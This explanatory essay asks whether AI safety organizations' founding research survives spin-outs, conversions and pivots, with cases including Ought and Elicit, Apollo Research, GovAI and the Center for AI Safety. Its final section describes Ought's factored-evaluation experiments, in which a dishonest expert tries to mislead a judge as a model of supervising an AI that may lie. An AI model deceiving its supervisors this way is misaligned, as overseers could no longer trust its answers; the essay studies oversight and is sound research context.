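# Spinning out a new entity or changing direction in place: what happens to an AI safety organization's founding research

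## What is the choice, and how can one tell whether a research agenda survived it?

AI safety organizations are charities, companies and academic groups that try to reduce the harm advanced AI systems could do. Many began with a few researchers working on one question. An organization's *founding agenda* is the research programme set out in its early documents. Within a few years, the organization often also pays staff to do other work, such as building a product, running an evaluation service for AI developers, or campaigning for new laws.

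In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a company. It was founded in 2023 to study whether AI systems deceive the people who oversee them. By January, its staff were also evaluating models for AI developers and working on governance, and a separate team was forming to build software that monitors AI coding agents.

When a new activity begins inside an AI safety organization (the *parent*), its leaders can keep everything together or move something out. The nonprofit Ought, which studied how to automate careful reasoning, moved out its research assistant, Elicit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, moved out the evaluation team now called METR, and the campaign group ControlAI developed alongside the company Conjecture. Other leaders kept one organization and let its direction change. Judging which course is better for the founding research requires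 knowing what kind of change took place and what would count as survival.

### Ways to divide or redirect an organization

A *spin-out* moves an activity, with its staff and usually its assets, from the parent organization into a separate legal entity with its own leadership. The part that leaves can be larger than the part that stays. Ought, for example, sold its intellectual property to Elicit, transferred most of its staff, and expected to do very little itself for the next few years.

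In a *staff departure*, employees leave to found something new, and the parent organization does not agree to transfer anything to it. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, left in 2025 to lead Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Dyos (2025) reported the hostile reception in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

A *subsidiary* is a separate legal entity that the parent still controls. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business before the company restructured in 2025 and kept control afterwards. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025), the nonprofit continues to oversee the business and was to receive a stake worth roughly $130 billion in the restructured company.

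A *conversion* changes an organization's legal form without dividing its work. Luthien, a small AI safety group, converted from a nonprofit to a company in 2026, partly because the start-up programme it had joined accepts only for-profit businesses and partly because grants arrived too slowly. Apollo Research also converted, although its announcement used the words "spinning off", so an organization's own term for its change is a poor guide to what happened. Apollo left its fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses a project and receives donations for it, and moved its research, evaluations, governance and product work together into a new company. The company bought the intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer.

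A *pivot* is an announced change of direction inside one organization. For example, an institute pivots when its director closes the interpretability team and tells donors that policy work will replace it.

*Mission drift* is a gradual change in what an organization does that nobody there openly decided on, or that departs from its stated purpose. In the standard example, microfinance lenders set up to serve the poor make larger loans and end up with wealthier clients. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao), which cites that case, defines drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image, and argues that drift can help an organization adapt. Tremblay Boire (2014) divides drift in nonprofits by its cause. In administrative drift, management and fundraising crowd out the programmes. In programmatic drift, an organization takes on programmes that do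 not fit its mission because they bring in money. Programmatic drift is the more obvious danger for a research group with a marketable product, but a group without a product can still suffer administrative drift if its best people spend their time on grant applications.

### The legal forms

Most of the organizations in question take one of three US legal forms. One is the 501(c)(3) nonprofit, which can receive tax-deductible gifts but can do only limited lobbying. By default, the US tax agency (IRS) judges case by case whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of the organization's activities, considering staff time as well as money. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, that limit starts at 20% of spending for the smallest organizations, falls in steps for larger ones and never exceeds $1 million. A charity that spends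 $3 million a year could spend up to $300,000 of it on lobbying, which is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5% of the rest.

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit has no such limit. According to the IRS, it may make lobbying its primary activity if the lobbying relates to its social welfare purpose. Its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts.

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. This duty protects directors' freedom to decide much more than it constrains them. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not get the highest price for stockholders (CLS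 Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance (the threshold can be lower for listed companies), and directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. The charter can also name a benefit as broad as "scientific progress", in which case directors could close the founding research programme without departing from the stated purpose.

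### What can happen to the agenda

After any of these changes the founding agenda can meet four ends:

- It continues at the parent.
- It moves to the new entity.
- It continues elsewhere, because former staff take it to a university, a company or another nonprofit.
- It stops.

These can mix. For example, two theorists may stay while an experimentalist takes half of the programme to a university. Whether an agenda continues elsewhere or stops matters a good deal, because one that continues elsewhere is lost to the parent but not to the field.

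An organization's surviving name is not evidence for any of the four, because a legal entity can exist for years with nobody on its payroll. Mission statements are hardly better. In October 2026, Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc* still said that Ought was "currently building Elicit", years after Elicit had become a separate company. The same words appear in Ought's tax return for the year to February 2023, which Siviq's *Ought Inc* reproduces, and they were true then. Elicit says its mission is the same as Ought's, to scale up good reasoning using machine learning. A laboratory that runs experiments on reasoning and a company that sells a literature search tool can both sincerely hold that mission, so it doesn't show which of them does the original research, or whether either does.

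There is also some evidence that nonprofits change their mission statements to follow their peers'. Koch (2014) found that the services and beneficiaries named in peers' mission statements helped predict later changes in a nonprofit's own. An organization may therefore reword its mission while its researchers continue the same work, or keep the wording after they have left.

### Four signs of survival

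Better evidence that the agenda survived is that it still has people working on it, dedicated funding, new publications, and someone with the power to set its direction.

Staff pages are the natural place to start checking who stayed, especially archived copies from before and after the change. Job titles can be uninformative. Several people on Apollo Research's staff page are each a "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean a researcher or a product engineer, so it helps to match names against the bylines of recent papers. US nonprofits' tax returns, filed on Form 990, also list the names, titles and pay of officers and the best-paid employees. ProPublica's *Ought Inc* collects that organization's returns, in which individual researchers appear and disappear from year to year.

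In the programme section of Form 990, the IRS requires charities to report significant new programmes and any they have ceased, and to state their spending on each of the three largest. For a spin-out, the most useful public document may be the IRS schedule *Liquidation, Termination, Dissolution, or Significant Disposition of Assets* (2024), which a charity must also complete if it disposes of more than a quarter of its net assets. The charity must report the recipient, the value of the assets and the method of valuation, and disclose whether any of its officers, directors or key employees will work for, govern or own part of the recipient.

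Grant records add detail when donors earmark their gifts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $2.74 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. The same foundation's $22.7 million of October 2026 is general support, which Epoch AI's leaders could spend on any part of their work. An organization's assets are even weaker evidence that its research agenda survived. In the year to February 2025, according to Siviq, Ought held $10.1 million in assets and spent $43,510. That spending is too low to pay for a research team.

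Tax records have two further weaknesses. They come late, as with Ought's return for the year to February 2023, which was signed in January 2024. They also cover only nonprofits. A PBC files no Form 990. The Delaware Code requires it to report to its stockholders on its public benefit every two years, but it doesn't have to publish that report unless its charter or bylaws require it. When a nonprofit spins out a company, outsiders can still read the parent's accounts but can no longer track the money that moved to the company.

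Published papers, technical posts and code show what people worked on, but their dates can mislead. A paper that comes out eight months after a split may report experiments finished before it, so publications from the second and third years are better evidence than those from the first. A paper's topic also matters more than the organization named on it, because a parent organization that publishes on a new topic has survived, but its founding agenda may not have. A gap in publications is harder to interpret, because theoretical work can go a long time without a result worth publishing.

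Someone must have the power to hire for the agenda, choose its next problem and refuse to lend its researchers to other projects. Changes of leadership are often public. METR, for example, announced in a post that its president had become executive director and that another leader, Beth Barnes, had moved to head of research. Formal control can lie with someone other than the public leaders. Ought's return for the year to February 2023 lists one person as the organization's sole member, with the exclusive right to elect its directors, which the board list alone would not show. Authority over the mission is also different from authority over the agenda. Apollo Research has reserved board seats for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations, but such a director could in good conscience support a different line of research.

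These signs can disagree. Three researchers who have a year's funding and publish steadily are keeping an agenda alive even if no senior person cares about it, though its prospects are not good. A research director with a budget but no researchers has at most the means to restart one. People and new work are the best evidence of whether an agenda is alive now, while money and power matter more for whether it will still exist in two years.

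### Why the share of staff misleads

Suppose an organization employs ten people, four on its founding agenda and six on a product. The product team leaves to form a company. Without the product's income, the parent can afford only three of the four researchers. The table compares this with a second invented case, in which the organization does not split and grows to forty people.

| | Staff on the agenda | All staff | Agenda's share |
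|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Parent after the split | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Undivided organization after growth | 8 | 40 | 20% |

The founding agenda's share of an organization doesn't measure how much research gets done. The split raises that share from 40% to 100% in the parent, which looks like success, but the agenda loses a quarter of its staff. In the undivided organization, the share halves, which looks like drift, but twice as many people work on the agenda. Share does help indicate who is likely to win an argument over priorities, so it belongs with the evidence on power.

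Where the fourth researcher went also matters. If she joined the product company to write software, she stopped working on the agenda, but if she took the same problem to a university, four people are still working on it in two places.

### The comparison that nobody can observe

Even a careful count of this kind cannot measure the split's effect. The number of researchers fell from four to three, but the effect is 3 − *x*, where *x* is the number there would have been had the organization stayed together, and nobody ever observes *x*. If all but one of the researchers would have moved to the product, *x* is 1 and the split saved two research posts. If nothing would have changed, *x* is 4 and the split eliminated one post. If the product's profits would have paid for two more researchers, *x* is 6 and the split left the organization with three fewer posts than it would have had.

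There are partial substitutes, but all have faults. One can extend the trend from before the split, but leaders often divide an organization because something has just changed, such as a funder's priorities or demand for the product. One can look at similar organizations that stayed whole, but they may have done so because they had nothing an investor would buy, or because their researchers and product staff got on well. What leaders wrote at the time about the alternatives is also useful, though they were usually defending a decision they had already made. With only a few cases, such evidence can make one account more plausible than another, but it cannot quantify *x*.

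A research agenda that survives has also not necessarily succeeded. Some agendas stop being worth pursuing because the method does not scale, somebody else answers the question, or AI systems change so much that the answer no longer matters. Keeping people on such an agenda wastes their time and the donors' money, and its leaders are right to close it. The four signs cannot distinguish this from a good agenda that ended because its engineers were moved to the product, since the people, money and papers disappear in both cases. A dated explanation can distinguish them if it was written before the new activity became the more attractive place to work, and ideally it includes negative results that other researchers can check.

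## Why would a split protect the founding research, and why might it end it?

One argument for a split is that research in an organization that stays together can suffer what sociologists call *goal displacement*, in which people start to treat a means to the organization's goal as the goal itself. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, traced this process in bureaucracies. To make staff reliable, an office trains them to follow rules strictly. They grow attached to the rules, forget what the rules are for, and keep applying them in cases nobody foresaw. One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. US officials held up his citizenship because the expedition had broken his five years of continuous residence, although he had travelled on an American ship.

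Michels, in *Oligarchy*, looks at people's positions instead of their habits, using the European socialist parties and trade unions of the early twentieth century. At first their officers kept their ordinary jobs and took little or no pay. As the organizations grew, the work came to require expertise, full-time officials took it over, and the members lost any real ability to check them. A party post also became a career. Of the 141 students at the German socialists' training school in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the movement or found a post in it straight afterwards. Michels thought this would leave "an indelible stamp of conservatism" on even the most revolutionary party.

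Neither account is about research groups, but the same steps apply fairly well to them. Suppose a safety group starts selling software to pay for its research. It sets a sales target, makes someone responsible for it and, before long, employs a team whose salaries depend on meeting it. Managers begin to ask whether each new project will help sales, and the researchers learn to justify their work that way. This can happen while everyone there still believes in the research.

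A spin-out interrupts the process by moving the sales target, and the people responsible for it, to another organization, but the underlying tendency remains. Merton also describes officials resisting changes to their routines out of pride in their craft, and researchers have plenty of that pride. A team that no longer has to defend its work to anyone may keep refining a method long after it has stopped being a good way to make AI safer.

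### Attention and money

The simplest argument for splitting is that a director's time is limited. In a single organization, one person has to hire, raise money and settle disputes for both the research and the product, and the product causes more emergencies because it has customers. Failed software has to be repaired the same day, while a proof can wait, so the research can be postponed week after week. With two organizations, each activity can have its own dedicated leader.

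A split can protect the research only if there are two leaders. A founder can seriously run only one of the organizations, and often chose the research problems, knows the donors and persuaded the researchers to join. If the founder goes with the product, the research gets undivided attention from somebody who may have none of those advantages. *Governing for Impact*, a study of how growing businesses preserve a mission, lists three things that can erode it: changes in the founder's role, a new legal form, and the arrival of influential investors in decision-making roles. A research agenda that moves into a spin-out company may face all three in its first year, while one that stays behind avoids the investors but may lose the founder.

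Separate organizations can also raise money from different people. Investors want a return, so they don't want their capital spent on theory that anyone may use for free, and donors who want the theory don't want to subsidize a sales team. After a split, each group can fund the work it wants, and a nonprofit parent can keep receiving tax-deductible gifts while the company sells shares.

A split's effect on the research budget depends on whether the product made or lost money for the parent. In an invented example, the research costs $1.2 million a year. Donors give $800,000, and the product's surplus covers the other $400,000. After the split, donors must give 50% more to keep the same team, unless the parent negotiated for shares or royalties. But many young products have no surplus. If the product was instead losing $400,000 a year and the parent was covering the loss with donations, the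 split frees that money for research.

The amount of money left with the parent may matter too. Grimes and colleagues argue that when backers and staff want different things, an organization is most likely to change its core work if its leaders have either very little money at their discretion or a great deal. Leaders with little follow whoever will pay them, and leaders with a lot can afford pet projects. In the middle, an organization can pay for its main work and not much else. Grimes and colleagues support this theory with examples such as America Online's purchase of Time Warner, but they have not tested it. If they are right, a split could endanger the parent's research by leaving it with so little money that it has to look for contracts, or so much that its directors start something new.

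### One activity or two

Research on social enterprises, which combine a charity's purpose with a business, can help predict what an organization will lose in a split. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes *differentiated* from *integrated* hybrids. Wolf and Mair (2019) define a differentiated hybrid as one that runs two streams of activity, one aimed at profit and the other at the social mission. An integrated hybrid pursues both through a single activity. Many microfinance lenders are integrated, because the borrowers who pay the interest are also the people the lender exists to help.

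Maretich, in *How Social Enterprises Can Protect Mission and Deliver Profit*, summarizes work by Ebrahim and colleagues on how each type of hybrid drifts from its mission. In a differentiated hybrid, managers under financial pressure reinvest revenue in the business when it should go to the beneficiaries. In an integrated hybrid, the product stops doing the good it was meant to do, for instance because the intended clients can no longer afford it, even though the business may be thriving.

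A safety group that sells ordinary consulting to pay for theory is differentiated. Splitting it cuts off the researchers' funding, which a donor can replace. A group whose product is also its experiment is closer to the integrated type, because the researchers learn where their ideas fail from how people use the product. If that group splits, the researchers lose the data, the users and the engineers who ran the system, and a grant won't easily replace those. The new company may be willing to share data at first, but its customers may object, and its managers will have more urgent work than preparing data for another organization.

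Evaluation teams can help researchers in a similar way. A theorist whose colleagues test new AI models learns early which assumptions about those models are wrong. The theorist also benefits from the evaluators' reputation when applying for grants or recruiting. After a split, the two groups can still talk, but someone has to arrange it.

So the split that looks tidiest on an organization chart could do the most harm if the two halves were one piece of work. The popularity of separation is also weak evidence for it. *In Search of the Hybrid Ideal* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2012) traces the practice to an old assumption that earning revenue had little to do with creating social value, which led most organizations that wanted both to run them separately.

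Some measures against mission drift are milder than a split. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) sorts strategies into those that put the activities in separate parts of an organization and those that integrate them, for example through careful selection and socialization of staff. A research department with its own budget and director gets much of the benefit of undivided attention, but the people above it can take away both the budget and the director.

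### Conflicts of interest

When an organization both performs evaluations and sells a product, its evaluators have a reason to go easy on the product's customers. Even if they don't, outsiders can't tell. Campaigners have a similar problem when the law they are promoting would create demand for something their colleagues sell. A split should remove both the temptation and the suspicion, but only if the people with a stake in the product have no role in the evaluations or campaigns.

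Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In 2024 he played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for advanced AI, according to Fortune (2024). He also had a stake in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools and launched publicly on 16 July that year. Three days later Pirate Wires (2024), an outlet critical of the bill, argued that Gray Swan looked well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require.

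Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it had no position on the bill, was not a compliance auditor and did not depend on the bill for its business. In the same statement, it announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and continue as an unpaid adviser, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". Pirate Wires describes his original role as co-founder, Fortune as investor and Gray Swan as adviser. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

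The Center and Gray Swan were already separate organizations, but that didn't prevent the complaint, because the conflict came from one person's shares. The remedy was for that person to give them up. The same problem would arise if a founder spun out a company, kept a stake in it and continued to run the nonprofit, or if the nonprofit held the shares itself. Those shares might be the research team's best source of future income, but they would also give the nonprofit's evaluators a reason to hope the company does well. Leaders who want both independence and money from a split may have to choose between them.

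Hendrycks stayed with the nonprofit and was still its executive director in June 2026. That month, the Center for AI Safety (2026) appointed Devin Kim as president to add operational and technical leadership, and announced a new Washington organization, the Frontier Security Institute. Appointing a second leader is another way to ease the shortage of attention, and it doesn't require anyone to give up the research.

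### Lobbying limits

A campaign can come to need more lobbying than the charity running it is allowed to do. A charity can choose a numerical limit on its lobbying, which rises with its total spending but stops rising once it spends $17 million a year. A smaller charity has a lower limit, and any time a researcher spends drafting legislation, even a month, counts toward it.

Moving the campaign to a 501(c)(4) removes the constraint, but it does not require a spin-out, since the charity's leaders can set up an affiliate and keep control of it. Pirate Wires reports that a lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047. A campaign therefore needs its own legal entity for tax reasons, but not necessarily its own leaders. Protecting the research is a better reason for separate leaders, because researchers will find it easier to publish results that are awkward for the campaign,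 or to work with companies that oppose it, if they and the campaign have different directors.

### When one part fails

Separate organizations can survive each other's closure. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a good example, though its leaders did not separate for that reason. Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up in 2005. In a post to supporters, GovAI explained that it left because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role, the university would not let him hold both jobs, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. Its leaders had already been considering a nonprofit because the administrative burden would be much lower, and most of GovAI's members worked outside Oxford anyway.

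GovAI became independent in June 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Meanwhile, FHI increasingly ran into bureaucratic hurdles at Oxford, FHI researcher Anders Sandberg said, according to The Decoder. FHI's closing statement, quoted by 404 Media, says that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and that the institute closed on 16 April 2024. By then GovAI did not depend on the Faculty for anything.

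This is evidence that separation can protect a research group, but in this case it protected the group that left. FHI's other programmes, on subjects from whole brain emulation to decision theory, lost their institutional home. It is hard to say whether GovAI's departure weakened FHI. FHI lost a team and some prominent people, but the Faculty made the decision to close it. Whether a split protects founding research may therefore depend on which organization keeps the research and which is more likely to fail.

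GovAI also took longer to become independent than the date suggests. For a time, the trustees of its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, held legal authority over it. GovAI's own advisory board was to take over that authority later, and until then the board's recommendations were not binding, as GovAI explained in its conflict-of-interest policy.

The move removed one difficulty but created a possible conflict of interest. Dafoe was to co-lead GovAI while working at DeepMind, and a commenter on the announcement asked how such a group could study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decision, and that it was aiming for a board on which no single sector, whether industry, policy or academia, had a majority.

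A shared donor can undo the protection a split provides. Two organizations with separate boards and bank accounts can still fail in the same year if they rely on the same foundation and it changes its priorities. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and just under $800,000 from the two other sources listed on the EA Forum, so roughly four-fifths of its listed funding came from one foundation.

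### Staff follow the growing organization

The most direct threat to the research is losing the people who do it. A spin-out company can offer shares, which a nonprofit can't, as well as higher pay and a growing team. It also needs many of the same people as the research, especially engineers who can build experiments quickly. Departures make further departures more likely, because a theorist whose two best colleagues have left has less reason to stay.

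Staff also drift towards the growing activity in undivided organizations, where they can do so without changing employer. But an undivided organization can reverse the drift. A manager can lend an engineer to the product team for a month and then ask for her back. After a split, she would have to take a new job to make the same move, and her old manager could not recall her. On the other hand, the research director of a separate organization can refuse to lend her at all. A split is therefore likely to help the research if researchers were being reassigned against their wishes, and to harm it if they wanted to leave and stayed only because they could easily do both jobs.

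### When supporters think the work is finished

Donors may also conclude that an organization has done its job. The best-known example of this danger is the US campaign against polio. President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938, and its volunteers raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts. The sociologist David Sills studied these volunteers for his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, while a vaccine was making their original purpose obsolete (e-Volunteerism, *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*). The case came to illustrate *goal succession*, which the management blog Martins Library (2013) defines as introducing new goals when an organization has achieved or discarded its old ones. In goal succession, unlike goal displacement, the leaders choose the new goal openly.

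Sills's book appeared before the foundation announced its choice. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the foundation made it. In 1951 its president, Basil O'Connor, was already comparing himself to the head of a car company whose model was about to become obsolete. His staff commissioned a Gallup survey of 2,000 people, enlisted Columbia University researchers to interview 234 chapter leaders, and drew up 28 criteria for a new programme. In July 1958, three years after the announcement that the vaccine worked, O'Connor added arthritis, birth defects and other conditions to the foundation's work.

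None of this planning kept donors giving. Contributions passed $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years and did not return to that level until the 1980s. The public thought polio was over, but the foundation was still paying for the care of people who had already caught it. By 1959 its chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. O'Connor had promised to continue the aid, but he ended it in 1960. Caring for these patients was the unfinished part of the founding task, and it lost its funding because the foundation had been so successful at preventing new cases.

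A research nonprofit that has just spun out a promising company may give its donors a similar impression. They read that the project has matured, see people they know at the company, and assume that little work continues at the nonprofit. The effect should be weaker than it was for the polio foundation, because most AI safety groups depend on a few professional grantmakers who can ask what the remaining researchers plan to do. But with so few donors, one donor's mistaken impression can be enough to end the research.

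The polio foundation's later history also offers some support for splitting. In 1964 it handed its arthritis programme to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation, whose new president, William Clark, had been the polio foundation's director of medical care. The polio foundation then concentrated on birth defects, and in 1965 contributions rose for the first time in a decade. That fits the argument about undivided attention, although the foundation also stepped up public education and began training volunteers at about the same time.

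### A shared mission with no one responsible for the old task

When two organizations share a mission as broad as making advanced AI safe, a specific task is easily neglected. The company can refer questions about long-term research to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit can refer questions about results to the company, while nobody may be responsible for finishing the experiments that began the project.

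Grimes and colleagues help to explain why outsiders might not notice. They argue that an organization whose actions no longer match its image first tries to explain the mismatch away, often by describing itself more broadly. Tesla Motors, for example, became Tesla when it moved into energy storage. If explanations fail, its leaders change how it is governed, sometimes by separating the activities that don't fit, as Disney did in the 1980s when it released films for adults under the name Touchstone. This separation is meant to restore outsiders' confidence that the organization knows what it is doing, and it can fully achieve that even if no one is left working on the founding research.

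To keep the founding research from being dropped in a split, the organization can assign it beforehand in an agreement that specifies who will lead it, how much money they will have and which question they will work on next. If the plan only commits both organizations to safety, the research may end up without a leader, funding or a next question.

### When abandoning the agenda is the right decision

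The founding research may not always be worth protecting. Grimes and colleagues point out that consistency can also harm an organization. They give the example of Liz Claiborne, a clothing company that built its whole business around formal clothes for professional women. When offices relaxed their dress codes in the 1990s, the company made piecemeal adjustments when it needed a larger change, and its performance declined. A safety agenda designed for one kind of AI system could likewise become less useful when developers start building another.

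Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh? Then Time to Head Upstream*, object that this theory treats a mission as an organization's single, orienting purpose. Many research groups begin with several purposes. A group founded to do research and train researchers can move money from research to training without departing from its mission, even though its research shrinks. It is therefore better to follow the research agenda than to argue about whether the organization has drifted.

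A split protects a research agenda from a busy product team whether the agenda is good or bad, so it can make a justified change of direction harder. In an undivided organization, a director who closes a failing research line can offer the researchers other work. If the research line is the whole organization, closing it means dismissing everyone, so the director has a strong reason to keep believing in it.

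### What one should observe

Each explanation implies something that outsiders can check against staff lists, accounts and publications.

| Explanation | What one should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *The split protects the research* | | |
| Undivided attention | A full-time research leader; steady or rising output in the second and third years | The post stays empty, or its holder also works for the other organization |
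| Separate funders | New gifts for the research, while investors pay for the product | Gifts stay flat or fall |
| Fewer conflicts of interest | Evaluations or campaigns that would have hurt the parent's business | The same people own or govern both organizations |
| No lobbying limit | The campaign spends more than the parent legally could | Spending stays below the old ceiling |
| Protection from the other's failure | One organization closes and the other's team carries on | One donor's withdrawal ends both |
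| *The split ends the research* | | |
| Staff follow growth | Former researchers reappear on the company's staff page | Those who leave go to other research groups |
| Lost revenue, data and prestige | Budgets fall by about the old surplus; experiments using the product's data stop | The research never used them, or an agreement keeps them flowing |
| The founder can lead only one | The organization without the founder loses researchers and donors first | A successor recruits new researchers |
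| Donors think the work is finished | Gifts fall while the team and its plans are intact | Gifts fall only after the researchers have left |
| Nobody holds the old task | Both organizations claim the mission, but neither names a person or budget for the research | A named researcher publishes on the original question |

In several of these explanations the researchers end up leaving, and the order of events helps to tell the explanations apart. If gifts fall after the researchers leave, the donors were responding to the departures. If resignations begin the month after the founder announces a move to the company, the founder's choice is the more likely cause. A split cannot have caused departures that began a year before anyone proposed it, and such departures suggest that the organization was already failing to hold on to its research.

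## Did Ought's research on reasoning survive the creation of Elicit?

Ought was a small research nonprofit in San Francisco that co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller led until August 2023. Its founding agenda was *factored cognition*, which Ought (2018) described as answering difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces and giving them to people or programs that don't know the big picture.

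This mattered for AI safety because people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check as a whole. For example, nobody can test a thirty-year policy forecast without waiting thirty years, but if the forecast consists of small steps, people may be able to check each one. Two proposals for training AI safely depend on something like this. In *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), copies of a model solve a hard problem in pieces, and developers then train a new model to reach the same answer directly. In *debate*, two models argue in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, Ought ran its studies to learn whether such approaches were viable.

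### A worked example

In an online question session in August 2022, staff at Ought showed how they would break down the question "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind medical trial, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment, so staff split the question into one about the participants and one about the researchers. They then split the question about the participants into whether there was a placebo and whether people knew if they were taking it. The breakdown ends with a question simple enough for a weak model to answer, such as whether a given paragraph states that there was a placebo.

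Suppose the paper has sixty paragraphs. Sixty workers, human or machine, each read one and look for a placebo, and the worker with paragraph 12 finds that the control group took sugar pills. Another sixty look for signs that participants knew which group they were in, and the worker with paragraph 41 finds that the sugar pills tasted sweet and that most participants guessed their group correctly. One more worker, who sees only these two findings, concludes that the participants were not blinded, so the study was not double-blind.

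Anyone who doubts this answer can read paragraph 41. If a single model reads the whole paper and answers "no", the reader has nothing similar to check. But the method can fail where a single model might not, such as when the evidence consists of faint hints in ten paragraphs. All the workers may correctly report that their paragraph settles nothing, and the combined answer will be wrong.

### Experiments with people

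In 2018 language models were too weak to do this work, so Ought's staff gave the small steps to people. They began slowly, and much of their effort in the first half of the year went into a joint project with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that used people's quick judgments to predict what they would conclude after long thought. The project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, and Ought admitted that the scientific gain was small.

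The first group experiments followed that autumn. In seven one-hour sessions, seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organizations worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test. An app showed each person one piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds. Ought (2018) found that a group needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person five to ten minutes, so the groups finished only a few. In a second experiment, participants took turns on each programming puzzle, working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. This was only weak evidence against factored cognition, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, and strangers passed programming errors to each other. Stuhlmüller tentatively judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly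 easy nor surprisingly hard".

In March 2019 the staff changed the participants' task from producing an answer in pieces to judging, in pieces, which of two finished answers was better. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and the finished answers could come from any expert or any AI system, however its developers had trained it.

The new experiment was a fairly direct model of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor and may be lying. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, a new judge chose between the experts' two replies in a smaller version of the same contest. The experts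 could say anything but could not misquote the review.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reported that the staff had not yet shown that this worked reliably. The chains of questions became too long. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without answering the original question. The staff had also expected participants to discover good strategies by playing, but most of the strategies suited only this game.

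The last experiment in the series was simpler. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims that had their own quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. At least four judges then assessed each step without seeing the other steps, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments on 49 complete arguments. These were the best results at each level of detail, when the researchers required that more than 80% of the accepted claims be true:

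| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Evidence helped, but the extra level of subclaims, which makes the method factored, added only one true claim and removed one false one. Ought did not treat that difference as established. The researchers also chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, which took the median judgment and required 75% confidence, accuracy for the most detailed arguments fell to 55%.

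Some of the errors came from the weakness in the worked example. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning these as insults to immature adults. This was clear from the rest of the review but not from any short quotation.

The researchers did not conclude that the approach had failed, and they proposed clearer instructions, written rebuttals and larger arguments. They hoped eventually to show that accuracy improves with depth, and expected arguments five levels deep to work for many more claims. But Ought had already stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and its next project was software.

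### How Elicit grew inside Ought

In December 2018 Ought acknowledged that it needed to be clearer about how far it was a research lab and how far it was aiming at a product. Elicit began as a tool that, according to Ought, helped forecasters build probability distributions, track their beliefs and collaborate. The team then decided that good forecasts were limited more by the research behind them than by such tools, and turned Elicit into an assistant for reading scientific literature. Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) described a plan to study how researchers work, identify the basic operations, such as search, extraction and summarizing, and build each one with language models.

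Meanwhile, Ought's founding agenda took a new form, *process supervision*. Developers usually train AI systems by *outcome supervision*, which rewards whatever produces a good final result. Under process supervision, they judge whether each step is sensible. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) explains why having separate parts isn't enough to make a system process-based. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts the effect of a move, and one that estimates which moves are promising. Because training adjusts all three together to win games, none of them has to represent anything a person would recognize. In a process-based system, developers would train each part separately for a job that people understand.

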